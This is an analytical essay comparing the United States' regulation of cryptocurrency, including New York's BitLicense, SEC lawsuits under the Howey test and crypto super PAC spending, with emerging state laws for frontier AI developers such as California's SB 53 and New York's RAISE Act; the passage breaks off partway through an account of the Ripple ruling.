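# What crypto's regulatory history predicts for governing frontier AI

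## What is the crypto record, and why compare frontier AI with it?

Between 2015 and 2026 the United States tried to govern cryptocurrency, mostly with laws that legislators had written for other things. New York invented a licence. Federal agencies sued companies under securities statutes from the 1930s. The industry answered with some of the heaviest election spending of any business, and Congress passed one major crypto law and blocked another. Policy on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that train them, now has most of the same parts: state laws, lawsuits under old statutes, election money, and a dispute over preemption, which is the displacement of state law by federal law, wholly or in a stated area. Some of the money even comes from the same place. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has paid into super PACs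 for both industries. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.)

A crypto asset is a digital token whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly with no bank in charge. Some tokens, such as Bitcoin, change in price with the market, while a stablecoin is meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Most people buy and sell tokens through an exchange, a company that matches buyers with sellers and often holds customers' tokens for them, so a theft or fraud at the exchange can wipe out ordinary customers. Mt. Gox in Japan handled 80 percent of the world's Bitcoin trading before a hack bankrupted it, according to the legal scholar Kevin Werbach's *Digital Asset Regulation* (2023). Daily trading passed $100 billion in late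 2021. That year, by figures Werbach cites, about $14 billion went to addresses with known criminal links, only 0.15 percent of transaction volume.

Frontier AI developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train very large models on text, images and computer code in data centres full of specialised chips. They sell access through chat applications and software interfaces, and some publish the finished model for anyone to run. One model can write software, summarise a contract or answer questions about biology, so a regulator can tell little from the product about how it will be used. Crypto's losses fell mainly on people who had bought tokens, but a cyberattack or biological weapon built with an AI model's help would hurt people who had never used the model. Economists call such an effect an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the activity that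 caused it. Governments can set advance rules, which a company must meet before harm can occur, or impose after-the-fact liability, meaning penalties or damages once it has.

American crypto policy used both, in roughly this order:

- June 2015: New York's financial regulator issued the BitLicense, an example of state licensing, under which a firm must get permission, and meet conditions, before it may do business with the state's residents.
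- July 2017: The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment markets, concluded that existing securities law covered the tokens of a code-run investment fund named The DAO.
- December 2020: The SEC sued Ripple, the company behind the XRP token, for selling unregistered securities.
- November 2021: A working group of federal financial regulators urged Congress to legislate on stablecoins.
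- March 2022: President Biden signed an executive order telling federal agencies to coordinate their work on crypto.
- November 2022: FTX, one of the world's largest exchanges, went bankrupt owing its customers billions of dollars.
- June 2023: The SEC sued Binance, the largest exchange in the world, and Coinbase, the largest in the United States.
- November 2024: Crypto super PACs finished an election cycle in which they had spent $130 million, a figure from White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*.
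- July 2025: President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, a federal law on stablecoins.
- September 2026: The Senate voted 49 to 50 on the CLARITY Act, eleven votes short of the 60 it needed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).
- November 2026: Crypto super PACs spent more than $170 million on the midterm elections and saw several prominent candidates lose, as Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, reported.

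The September 2026 vote was on cloture, which lets a Senate bill move forward against opposition and normally takes 60 senators. The CLARITY Act is the main market-structure bill, meaning one that would divide oversight of crypto trading between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The industry wanted such a division largely because of the lawsuits in the list. It criticized them as "regulation by enforcement", which means setting policy through lawsuits and settlements under old statutes without first writing new rules.

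### Who gets the rules they want

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Unlike a company, the state can compel people, so an industry may want four things from it: cash, limits on new competitors, power over substitute products, and fixed prices. Stigler thought that industries usually prefer limits on new competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts rivals who then share it. For example, import quotas for American oil refiners cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Refiners would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but new refiners could have claimed part of it.

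Elected officials supply these favours because parties need votes and money, and an industry with a great deal at stake will provide them. The public seldom resists, because a policy that costs each voter a few dollars is not worth the trouble of studying, and most voters never learn of it. An official who refuses the industry risks being replaced. Industries denied their favours, Stigler wrote, "will dedicate themselves to the election of a more complaisant successor." They can now do this fairly directly by funding super PACs.

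Several recent writers have applied the argument to technology companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the largest technology firms as ideally placed to win favourable legislation. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that capture can happen without corruption, because regulators may depend on an industry's expertise or hope to work in it. The theory also fits a request that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made to a Senate committee in May 2023. According to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, he said a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. Such a licence would limit entry, but it might also be a sensible safety measure, and the theory offers no good way to distinguish a barrier to entry from a safety measure.

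That weakness goes back to Stigler's own evidence. He showed that American states with longer railway hauls allowed heavier trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks mainly threatened short-haul railways, so he took the pattern as a sign that railways had shaped the limits. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, suggest that states with long hauls may simply have had fewer people, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads. They also note that Congress deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade of Stigler's article, and that environmental and consumer laws passed against industry opposition. The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version of Stigler's theory. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), his view is that drug-approval rules and the bank reforms of 2010 may do real good and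 still favour large firms, which can handle the paperwork. An AI safety rule could easily have both effects.

According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory was misguided as a general account, and in the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test it. He had already proposed that the politics of a policy depend on whether its costs and benefits each fall on a few or on many. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) sets out what Wilson expected in each case. The table uses Wilson's names for the four kinds of policy. Its crypto and AI examples are judgements about where individual policies belong, since one industry can face all four kinds.

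| Who pays | Who gains | Kind of politics | Crypto | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Few | Client politics: the beneficiaries lobby quietly and few people object | Lighter trading rules for exchanges | Preemption of state AI laws without a strong federal replacement |
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics: reform needs a scandal or a determined politician | Licence conditions and fraud rules | Safety duties for frontier developers |
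| Few | Few | Interest-group politics: organised sides bargain and go to court | Stablecoin rules that affect bank deposits | Copyright disputes with publishers |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics: little organised conflict | No major example | Public research funded from general taxes |

Crypto and AI therefore share the two rows that matter most. Companies seeking relief have the advantage of client politics, while legislators seeking safeguards need something to help them overcome organised opposition. Gustavsson gives the example of American car-safety laws in the 1960s, which Congress passed over the objections of well-organised businesses. Wilson thought that dramatic events, unusual leadership or a change in public opinion could overcome such opposition.

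AI looks harder to govern than crypto in one respect, because future victims of an AI disaster cannot organise when nobody knows who they will be. The political scientist Charles Cameron makes the same observation about future victims of gun violence in his teaching chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land*. AI looks easier to govern in another respect, because it already affects groups with their own lawyers and lobbyists, such as publishers and unions. Organised opponents can turn client politics into interest-group politics, which Cameron calls "judo politics" when it is done deliberately.

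Whether a policy counts as a cost or a benefit can also depend on what it is compared with, a problem Gustavsson found when he applied Wilson's scheme to Swedish taxes. Cutting a high tax rate benefits a few people compared with current law, but they still pay more than they would with no tax. Similarly, a light federal AI standard would burden developers compared with having no law at all, but relieve them compared with the state laws it would displace. The preemption dispute is partly about which comparison to use.

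### Three readings of the crypto record

Crypto companies and their investors mostly see the record as a lesson about vague law. They say the SEC would not state which tokens were securities, sued firms that guessed wrong, and drove founders and trading abroad. Calanthia Mei, a co-founder of the company Masa, extended the argument to AI in a CoinDesk column, which Mindplex summarises as a warning that clumsy regulation put the United States behind in crypto and could do the same in AI. *AI and Crypto Are Becoming Regulatory Frenemies* (Brown, 2023) cites a British law of 1865 that required one member of a motor vehicle's crew to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

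The complaint about vagueness has support from outside the industry. Werbach, who favours regulating crypto, also found that the SEC had hesitated to say which tokens are securities. It is much harder to establish that firms left because of the vagueness. Trading volume is a poor measure of where the business went, because a 2019 study that Werbach cites found that about 95 percent of the volume on lightly regulated exchanges outside the United States was fake.

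Consumer advocates start from the losses. Nearly 7,000 people reported crypto scams to the Federal Trade Commission over several months from October 2020, with a median loss of $1,900, and in 2021 Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the SEC to regulate exchanges. In the advocates' view, rules were clearly needed and the industry's money weakened them. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Molly White, who tracks both industries' political spending, attributes much of the super PACs' leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them. That is plausible, and Stigler would have expected it. But fear is hard to observe from outside, since a senator who voted for a crypto bill may have been frightened, persuaded, or in favour all along.

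Some scholars prefer another precedent. For crypto, Werbach recommends the internet policy of the 1990s. The Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce told agencies to let private companies lead and to keep any necessary rules simple and predictable. Regulators then applied old duties where the reasons for them still held. For instance, the Federal Communications Commission refused to ban internet telephone calls but required services that connected to the ordinary telephone network to support emergency calls. Werbach helped to develop the 1997 framework as a government lawyer, so he is not a neutral judge of it. He concedes that finance differs greatly from selling books online because finance was regulated, for good reason, and bookselling was not.

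Others have applied the internet precedent to AI and found it less encouraging. In *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* (CSIS, 2023), Michael Frank pointed out that American law never properly settled who is liable when software causes physical harm, and that AI would inherit the gap. Frank preferred aviation's model for incident reports, in which airlines send anonymous data to a non-profit organisation instead of their regulator.

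Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* proposes financial regulation after the 2008 crisis as the precedent. Before 2008, some $60 trillion of bank-like activity sat outside regulators' view, and Paech concludes that governments must establish disclosure duties before a crisis because they cannot act on risks they cannot see. He acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect, since financial supervisors could agree on stability as their goal, whereas governments disagree about what digital regulation is for. Finance after 2008 is probably a better guide than crypto to designing AI rules, but crypto is the closer match on the politics of passing them, because the dates, the tactics and some of the donors overlap.

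People have compared crypto and AI directly since at least 2023. That September, John Rizzo (2023), a former Treasury spokesperson on digital assets, wrote that the AI industry could see its own future in Washington's treatment of crypto, though he allowed that the two technologies differ in substance. The CoinDesk headline, though, was *What Crypto Can Learn From AI About Getting Its Way in Washington* (2023), and the summary line said that crypto had yet to turn its popularity into influence over policymakers. Within fourteen months the crypto industry had spent $130 million on an election, and within two years it had a federal law.

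### From crypto's causes to AI

Predicting AI governance from crypto's history requires identifying what caused each crypto outcome and whether the same cause is at work in AI. For example, if a law passed because of a scandal, the prediction for AI depends on whether a comparable scandal has happened or is likely. The number of features the two industries share matters much less.

Finding the cause is difficult for the same reason that Stigler's truck data were inconclusive. The GENIUS Act became law eight months after the 2024 elections, and the industry's spending or the election of a president who supported the industry might explain it equally well. The CLARITY Act failed in September 2026 even though the super PACs had more money than before and the president backed the bill, as the title of NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) indicates.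 Money and a friendly president were therefore not enough, and any explanation of the GENIUS Act has to include something that the CLARITY Act lacked.

The crypto record is small, covering one industry in one country over eleven years, with two major federal bills and two elections in which the industry's present super PACs spent heavily. Two elections can prove little about how often such spending works. Suppose heavy spending succeeds at some fixed but unknown rate, and an analyst starts with no view about that rate. After one success and one failure, the analyst's 95 percent range for the rate still runs from about 9 percent to 91 percent. Even that range is too narrow, because the two elections shared donors and strategists and were not independent trials.

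Another difficulty is that AI's political strategists borrowed from crypto's campaign, so a similar result in AI may show only that the tactic spread. Some causes carry over with more certainty, usually because they are written into an institution's rules. For example, a contested AI bill needs 60 votes for cloture in the Senate, just as the CLARITY Act did.

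## What did state licensing do to crypto, and will state AI laws do the same?

Crypto companies waited years for New York's BitLicense, and some dropped their New York customers rather than apply. Yet a detailed study found that crypto firms based in the state raised more money afterwards than similar firms elsewhere. California and New York have since passed the first American laws written for frontier AI developers. Neither law requires developers to get permission before training or selling a model, whereas the permission requirement caused most of the trouble with the BitLicense.

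### What New York asked for

In June 2015, after the collapse of Mt. Gox, the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers in New York, issued the BitLicense rules (*Virtual Currencies*, Part 200 of Title 23 of the state's regulations). They require a licence from any business that does one of five things involving New York or its residents: sending virtual currency for other people, holding it for them, buying and selling it as a customer business, running an exchange service, or issuing or controlling a currency. The rules apply wherever the company is based, so an exchange in San Francisco with a single customer in Brooklyn had to apply or drop the customer. Shops and private investors need no licence, and neither do programmers who only write and distribute crypto software.

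Applicants had to send, under oath, biographies of their directors, senior officers and anyone holding ten percent or more of the shares. They had to hire an independent investigator to report on the officers and main shareholders, and supply fingerprints and two photographs of every employee with access to customers' funds. They also had to submit a forecast of the next year's accounts, the tax authority's confirmation that the firm owed no tax, and written policies covering every part of the rules. The department's superintendent then judged the applicant's finances, experience and "character and general fitness." The rules allowed 90 days for a decision, but that period began only when the superintendent deemed the application complete, and the superintendent could extend it.

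A licence holder must keep as much capital as the superintendent thinks its risks require. It must hold the same type and amount of crypto that it owes its customers, and it may not lend or pledge their assets. It also needs written approval before offering a materially new product, so a young software company may have to ask permission several times a year.

The application fee was $5,000, a small part of the total cost. In *Behind the “exodus” of bitcoin startups from New York* (Roberts, 2015), the head of the exchange Coinsetter said his company had spent nearly $50,000, and a lawyer for another exchange, Bitstamp, put its bill at about $100,000. Lawyers told Reuters that a finished application could run to 500 pages (*New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub*, 2016).

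### Who left, and who waited

ShapeShift, an exchange run by the bitcoin entrepreneur Erik Voorhees, stopped serving New York within days of the rules' release. Others followed when the deadline for applications passed in August 2015. Roberts named ten, including Kraken, Bitfinex, Poloniex and Paxful, without claiming that the list was complete. A few moved offices out of the state. Kraken, based in San Francisco, stopped serving New Yorkers, saying that the price of a licence "exceeds the market opportunity of servicing New York residents." A year later, a lawyer who advised crypto companies told Reuters that at least 15 firms were avoiding the state.

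Kraken's explanation accounts for much of the pattern. Applying cost about the same however much business a firm did in New York, so only firms with many customers there could spread the cost. Most of the best-funded companies, including Coinbase and Circle, stayed. By mid-August 2015, 22 companies had applied.

Few applicants got a quick answer. By October 2016 DFS had granted two licences and denied four applications, applicants had withdrawn four more, and 15 were pending. Genesis Global Trading applied in August 2015 and received the fifth licence in May 2018. According to *Inside New York's BitLicense Bottleneck* (Wieczner, 2018), the bitcoin payments company BitPay had also waited almost three years without a decision, and had to resubmit its paperwork when a financial quarter ended before DFS had decided. MonetaGo, a software company, concluded that it had never needed a licence, and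 withdrawing its application took eight months.

New York has granted about 40 BitLicenses since 2015, according to The Block's *Mastercard secures New York State BitLicense* (2026), though fewer may still be in use. The state's Department of Financial Services granted fewer than two a year in the first three years and has averaged more than four a year since.

Strict rules alone do not explain the early delay. Japan began licensing crypto exchanges in April 2017 and had issued 16 licences by the start of 2018. Washington State had licensed seven virtual currency companies by late 2016 under an older money transfer law. In New York, Benjamin Lawsky, the superintendent who had championed the rules, left just after they took effect, and several staff members who understood them soon followed. His permanent successor, Maria Vullo, arrived only in June 2016. Arnold Spencer, general counsel of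 the bitcoin ATM operator Coinsource, told Wieczner that none of New York's requirements was unreasonable on its own, "but it can't be a three-year process."

Understaffing at a regulator does more harm under a licensing law than under most other laws, because newcomers may not trade until the regulator acts, which can close the market to them. Most companies already operating in New York in 2015 could continue while they waited, so delays hurt later arrivals most. Nearly all the testimony about these burdens comes from companies that had applied for a license or left the state, and none of it measures how much money New Yorkers avoided losing.

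### Few states copied it

In 2020, Louisiana became the second state with a separate crypto licence, according to Cooley's *Louisiana’s Virtual Currency Licensing Law Taking Effect (Finally)* (2022). It used a model act from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for any state to adopt, rather than New York's text, as Katten's *Louisiana Serves Up New Virtual Currency Business Law Cajun Style* explains. Louisiana's regulator published the detailed rules only in October 2022. Hawaii legislators introduced the same model act in the state's House of Representatives as *Relating to Virtual-Currency Businesses* (2019), but the bill died.

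Most states that regulated crypto did so under their existing laws for money transmitters, companies that move money for customers. According to a legal notice on JD Supra, 49 states had such laws, almost all with different definitions, and Rhode Island would extend its own to virtual currency from 2020. A crypto company serving the whole country would therefore have faced dozens of state regulators even without the BitLicense.

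California took eleven years to follow New York. Its legislators had withdrawn two proposals by 2016. In September 2022 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a licensing bill, calling it "premature" when federal action was on the way, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Vetoes ‘Premature’ Crypto Oversight Bill for California*. He also objected to the cost, because the programme would have needed a loan in the tens of millions of dollars from the state's general fund, as National Law Review's *Governor Newsom Nixes Digital Financial Assets Licensing Bill* (2022) noted. He signed a successor, the Digital Financial Assets Law, in 2023, and in 2024 he signed a bill delaying its start from July 2025 to July 2026.

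According to Morrison Foerster's *California Digital Assets and Fintech Update* (2026), the office that reviews California regulations rejected the licensing rules in May 2026 and approved a corrected version on June 29, two days before the law's new effective date. On June 30 Newsom signed a bill repealing the law's chapter on stablecoins, because the federal GENIUS Act now covered them. Companies that had completed an application by July 1 may keep operating while they wait for a decision, so California avoided closing its market to them on the first day.

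Illinois passed its own law in August 2025, requiring exchanges, custodians and token issuers to register with the state, according to Mayer Brown's *Illinois Adopts Regulatory Regime for Digital Assets* (2025). Registration phases in during 2027. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Historic Legislation to Protect Consumers from Cryptocurrency Scams* (2025) presented the law as a response to weaker federal oversight under President Trump. Ten years after the BitLicense, only three other states had passed comparable laws, and each allowed more than a year between passage and full operation.

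### Did regulation put investors off?

If the BitLicense had damaged New York's crypto industry, investment there should have suffered. Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar tested this in *Regulation, information asymmetries and the funding of new ventures* (2024, revised May 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. They counted how many of 15 kinds of state crypto law each state had in force in each month from January 2010 to December 2022. The kinds included special licences, audit requirements, rules for crypto cash machines, tax treatment, and permission for state banks to hold crypto. The average count was about 1 and the highest was 7.

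The study then examined what pushed scores up. One more crypto complaint per million residents to the federal consumer-finance agency was associated with a score about 25 percent higher a month later. Spending on crypto lobbying was also associated with more law, with an estimated effect four times as large in "financial hubs." The authors conclude that consumers and investors both wanted rules and both got some, which does not fit the view that the industry fully captured regulators. This is the weakest part of the study. No national record of state lobbying exists, so the study used federal lobbying by companies headquartered in each state. Complaints and laws also both rose across the country as crypto grew, and the paper's description of this regression mentions no adjustment for that shared rise.

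For investment, they did adjust for fixed differences between states and for national trends when they compared states' scores with the money that crypto companies raised in private deals. In financial hubs, each extra point went with a rise of 0.185 in the logarithm of capital raised. An increase of one standard deviation, about 1.4 points, therefore went with a rise of about 0.26, or roughly 30 percent more capital. In the other states the estimate was 0.075, too imprecise to tell apart from zero. They defined hubs broadly, as the 25 of the 49 states in the sample whose finance and insurance sector was above the median in 2000–2009.

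States might pass crypto laws because crypto companies have gathered there, so the study turned to a single large change, the BitLicense. It matched crypto firms headquartered in New York with similar firms in other states, based on the firms' age, line of business and type of deal, the chief executive's gender and education, and the state's score. It followed 152 firms in total, from two years before the licence to two years after. Before the licence, the two groups' fundraising had moved together. Two years after the rules were introduced, the total capital raised by New York firms, relative to its level just before the rules, was 1.4 times that of the matched firms.

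The paper's explanation is that venture capitalists struggle to judge young companies, and that demanding disclosure rules make this easier. Its other results fit this explanation. Firms less than two years old gained more than older ones, and start-ups in their founding year raised about 22 percent, or $925,000, more in total. Foreign investors, small investment firms and firms new to crypto all put in more money, as expected if they had known least before. Young New York firms that were still in business in October 2023 had raised about three times as much as those that went bankrupt. In a test that treated California as if it had introduced the licence, the extra gains for young firms and start-ups disappeared.

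The average effect on all New York firms is less certain. In a simple regression, it is about 26 percent, or $1.1 million a firm. With controls for the firms' characteristics, the estimate is larger, but its margin of error includes zero. The gains for young firms and start-ups remain with the same controls.

These findings are compatible with the exits of 2015 because the study sorts firms by headquarters, whereas the licence applied to anyone with New York customers. When Kraken left, New Yorkers lost an exchange, but no New York firm lost funding. Many firms in the comparison group, all based outside New York, also had to apply for a licence or give up their New York customers, which makes the contrast between the two groups less clear. Licences themselves can hardly have reassured investors, since DFS had granted only three by the time the study period ended in September 2017. If the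 rules helped, they probably did so by making firms prepare for inspection, or by signalling that New York intended to allow the business.

Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that their index counts a state's laws and does not measure whether they are clear. A tax exemption and a compulsory licence each add a point, so strict and welcoming states can both score high. They also had no data on the losses of ordinary customers, whom the BitLicense was meant to protect, and venture capitalists may profit from a company whose customers lose money.

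The paper argues that its results extend to artificial intelligence, but this seems doubtful for frontier developers. The gains in New York went to small, obscure companies that investors could not easily assess, while the companies that train the most capable models have had little trouble attracting attention or money. The result might hold for small AI firms that want to sell to hospitals or banks, but the new state laws impose almost no requirements on small firms.

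### What California and New York require of AI developers

As with crypto, Newsom vetoed an AI bill and then signed a successor. SB 1047, which he vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, build in a means of shutting a model down and hire outside auditors. The successor he signed a year later dropped the heaviest duties and kept mainly disclosure, whereas the crypto bill he signed in 2023 kept the licence he had objected to.

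That law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, at what point it will add safeguards, and how it protects the model from theft. It must then follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

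The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report on it. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use only inside the company. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects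 employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Some in the AI industry later spent money against its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, made in early 2026, removed the ban on release, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the text with California's, including the $500 million revenue threshold. New York kept a 72-hour deadline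 for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amendments also create an AI office inside DFS, the department that runs the BitLicense. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with that office. Unlike a BitLicense application, the statement does not require the state to judge whether the company is fit to do business.

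| | BitLicense | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Any business handling virtual currency for New Yorkers, of any size | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Needed before doing business | A licence | A published framework, and a report with each new model | A published framework, and a report with each new model |
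| New products | Prior written approval | No approval | No approval |
| Main sanction | Refusal, suspension or loss of the licence | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| In force | June 2015 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Legislators in other states have introduced their own bills, including in Michigan and Illinois in 2025. Colorado's 2024 AI law instead covers automated decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. Colorado's legislators postponed it before it took effect, much as California's did with the crypto licence.

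### Will the AI laws have the same effects?

The California and New York AI laws mostly lack the features that caused the BitLicense's troubles. Developers can release a model in either state without waiting for official review, so understaffing at the regulator cannot delay a product. Small companies have no reason to leave, because the main duties do not apply to them. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a few safety staff and lawyers cost little compared with losing customers in the two states. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, while the state's crypto licence took almost three years, largely because disclosure needs far less new administration than licensing.

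A law of this kind tends to fail differently, by giving companies' lawyers a reason to promise little. DFS could refuse a crypto company whose plans were inadequate, but California cannot refuse a weak safety framework. The company writes the standard, and the state can punish it mainly for failing to publish one, lying, or breaking its own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The argument depended on how to read OpenAI's wording, and companies will notice that vaguer wording would have been safer.

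The penalties are also light. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A BitLicense holder that breaks the rules can lose the right to serve New York, which is a much stronger deterrent to a company determined to cut corners. So any warning from crypto's history is about what these laws may fail to prevent, since they contain little that would drive companies away.

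That would change if a state required approval before release, or made developers wait for an outside auditor to sign off. Few auditors can examine a frontier model, and DFS took nearly three years to issue five licences in a field it already understood better than it understands AI. A company could easily delay a release in New York alone, much as Kraken closed its New York accounts and stayed open elsewhere, even though it could not easily build a different version of a model for each state. An approval rule could still be justified, since the harm it aims to prevent could reach people in every state, including those whose legislators had not acted. But the legislature would need to fund the office before the rule took effect and set a deadline the office could not extend at will.

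### Are large states setting the national standard?

New York's BitLicense rules for crypto companies did not become a national standard. Companies could identify customers in New York and turn them away, and other states could rely on their money-transmitter laws. The BitLicense came closest to wider influence through California, which lets its regulator give conditional licences to companies that already hold a New York one. Morrison Foerster reported that California extended this in June 2026 to firms that New York had approved by January 1, 2025.

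State AI laws are better placed to spread than state crypto licensing was. A safety framework that a developer publishes for California is available everywhere, and writing a second, weaker one for other states would save almost nothing. The political scientist David Vogel called a similar process the "California effect," after the way the state's strict car-emission rules spread to other markets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so leaving the state would be harder for them than leaving New York was for an exchange with a few thousand customers there. Legislators have also begun to converge. New York amended its tougher act to match California's, so a company that complies with one has done most of the work of complying with the other.

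The standard the states are setting is modest. Several leading developers had published safety frameworks before any state required them, and SB 53 made that practice a legal duty for competitors who might have abandoned it. This makes it harder for a company to save money by not disclosing, but it does little to improve the best frameworks. Two large states can probably make disclosure the standard nationwide, but they would find it harder to impose expensive requirements, because companies would then have a reason to treat those states separately.

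Congress could also overrule state AI laws, and crypto shows how quickly a state's work can become moot. California's stablecoin chapter became law in 2023, was postponed for a year, and ceased to be law on June 30, 2026, the day before it would have taken effect.

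## What happens when agencies regulate by lawsuit instead of by rule?

While New York was writing a licence for crypto firms, federal regulators wrote almost no new rules for them. The SEC instead sued companies one at a time under securities laws from 1933 and 1934. This let it start quickly, and it won most of its early cases, but trial judges then disagreed about whether those laws covered tokens sold on exchanges. In 2025 a new administration dropped the main cases before any appeals court had settled the question.

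State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, are now using old statutes against AI developers. Their claims that a company misled people about safety will probably survive a change of administration. A claim that a model is too dangerous to build would require a much broader reading of the same statutes, and the FTC has abandoned one AI case that came close to making that claim.

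### The Howey test

The Securities Act of 1933 governs the sale of "securities," a term that covers shares, bonds and the vaguer "investment contract." A company that sells investment contracts must either register the sale with the SEC, which means publishing audited accounts and a description of the risks, or qualify for an exemption, for instance by selling only to wealthy investors. A platform where people trade such contracts generally has to register too. Few tokens resemble shares or bonds, so the SEC's authority over crypto rested mostly on the meaning of "investment contract."

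The Supreme Court defined "investment contract" in 1946, in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* The Howey company sold strips of its Florida citrus groves, and most buyers also signed a contract for a sister company to tend the trees, sell the fruit and share out the profits. The buyers did not want to grow oranges themselves, and the Court held that Howey was selling them investments even though the paperwork described land. Under the Court's test, a deal is an investment contract if people put money into a common enterprise and expect a profit from someone else's work. The Court wrote that the profit must come "solely" from that work, but later judges relaxed this to mean mainly.

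Suppose a start-up sells 50 million tokens at $1 each to pay for a file-storage network that it has yet to build. Customers will use the tokens to buy storage once the network runs. A court would take the test in four steps:

1. **Money.** Buyers pay in dollars or another cryptocurrency, and courts accept either.
2. **Common enterprise.** The start-up pools the $50 million and spends it on one network, so all the tokens gain or lose value together.
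3. **Expected profit.** The founders advertise that the price will climb and promise to get the token listed on exchanges. Someone who only wanted storage would hardly buy 10,000 tokens two years early.
4. **Other people's work.** The network does not exist, and only the founders can build it.

The sale meets every part of the test, so the start-up broke the law if it neither registered the sale nor qualified for an exemption. Suppose that five years later the network works, the founders have left, and a customer buys $20 of tokens to store photographs. The customer is not expecting a profit or relying on the founders, so this sale is probably not an investment contract, even though the token is the same.

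Most real trades fall somewhere between these two. In 2018 William Hinman, a senior SEC official, said the network behind ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, had become decentralised enough that current sales of ether were not securities transactions. Neither he nor the SEC specified how decentralised other networks had to be to qualify. In 2019 SEC staff published a list of relevant factors, and Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who disliked the agency's approach, counted 38.

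### From The DAO to Ripple

The DAO, a fund run by code, raised about $150 million worth of ether in 2016. Token holders were to vote on which projects to back and share the returns. Within weeks, a hacker drained about a third of the money. In July 2017 the SEC made its first major statement on tokens, a report saying that the DAO's tokens were securities, but it brought no charges.

The last step of the test was the difficult one, because holders who vote might be relying on their own efforts. The SEC answered that a small group of "curators" chose which proposals reached a vote, and that thousands of holders who did not know one another's names could hardly organise to overrule them. The report took few of the SEC's resources and put every later token seller on notice.

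Lawsuits and settlements followed. In December 2017 the SEC stopped Munchee, the maker of a restaurant-review app, from raising $15 million. Munchee had said users would spend its tokens on meals, but it had also promoted them as likely to rise in value. In 2020 the SEC won in court against two messaging companies, Telegram, which had raised about $1.7 billion, and Kik, which had raised about $100 million. The consulting firm Cornerstone Research counted 20 SEC crypto cases in 2021, 30 in 2022, 46 in 2023, 33 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. The peak came in the year after FTX failed, under Gary Gensler, President Biden's appointee as chair.

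However, the case that did most to divide the courts began under a Trump appointee, Jay Clayton, in the last days of his term as chair. The SEC sued Ripple and two of its executives in December 2020 for raising more than $1.3 billion through XRP without registering. Judge Analisa Torres ruled in July 2023 and split Ripple's sales by type of buyer:

- **Institutional sales, about $729 million.** Hedge funds and other large buyers had signed contracts with Ripple and heard its plans for XRP. They expected Ripple's work to raise the price, so these were investment contracts, and Ripple had broken the law.
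- **Exchange sales, about $758 million.** Ripple had also sold XRP anonymously on exchanges, where buyers could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to a stranger. Torres held that such buyers could not have been relying on Ripple's promises in the same way.

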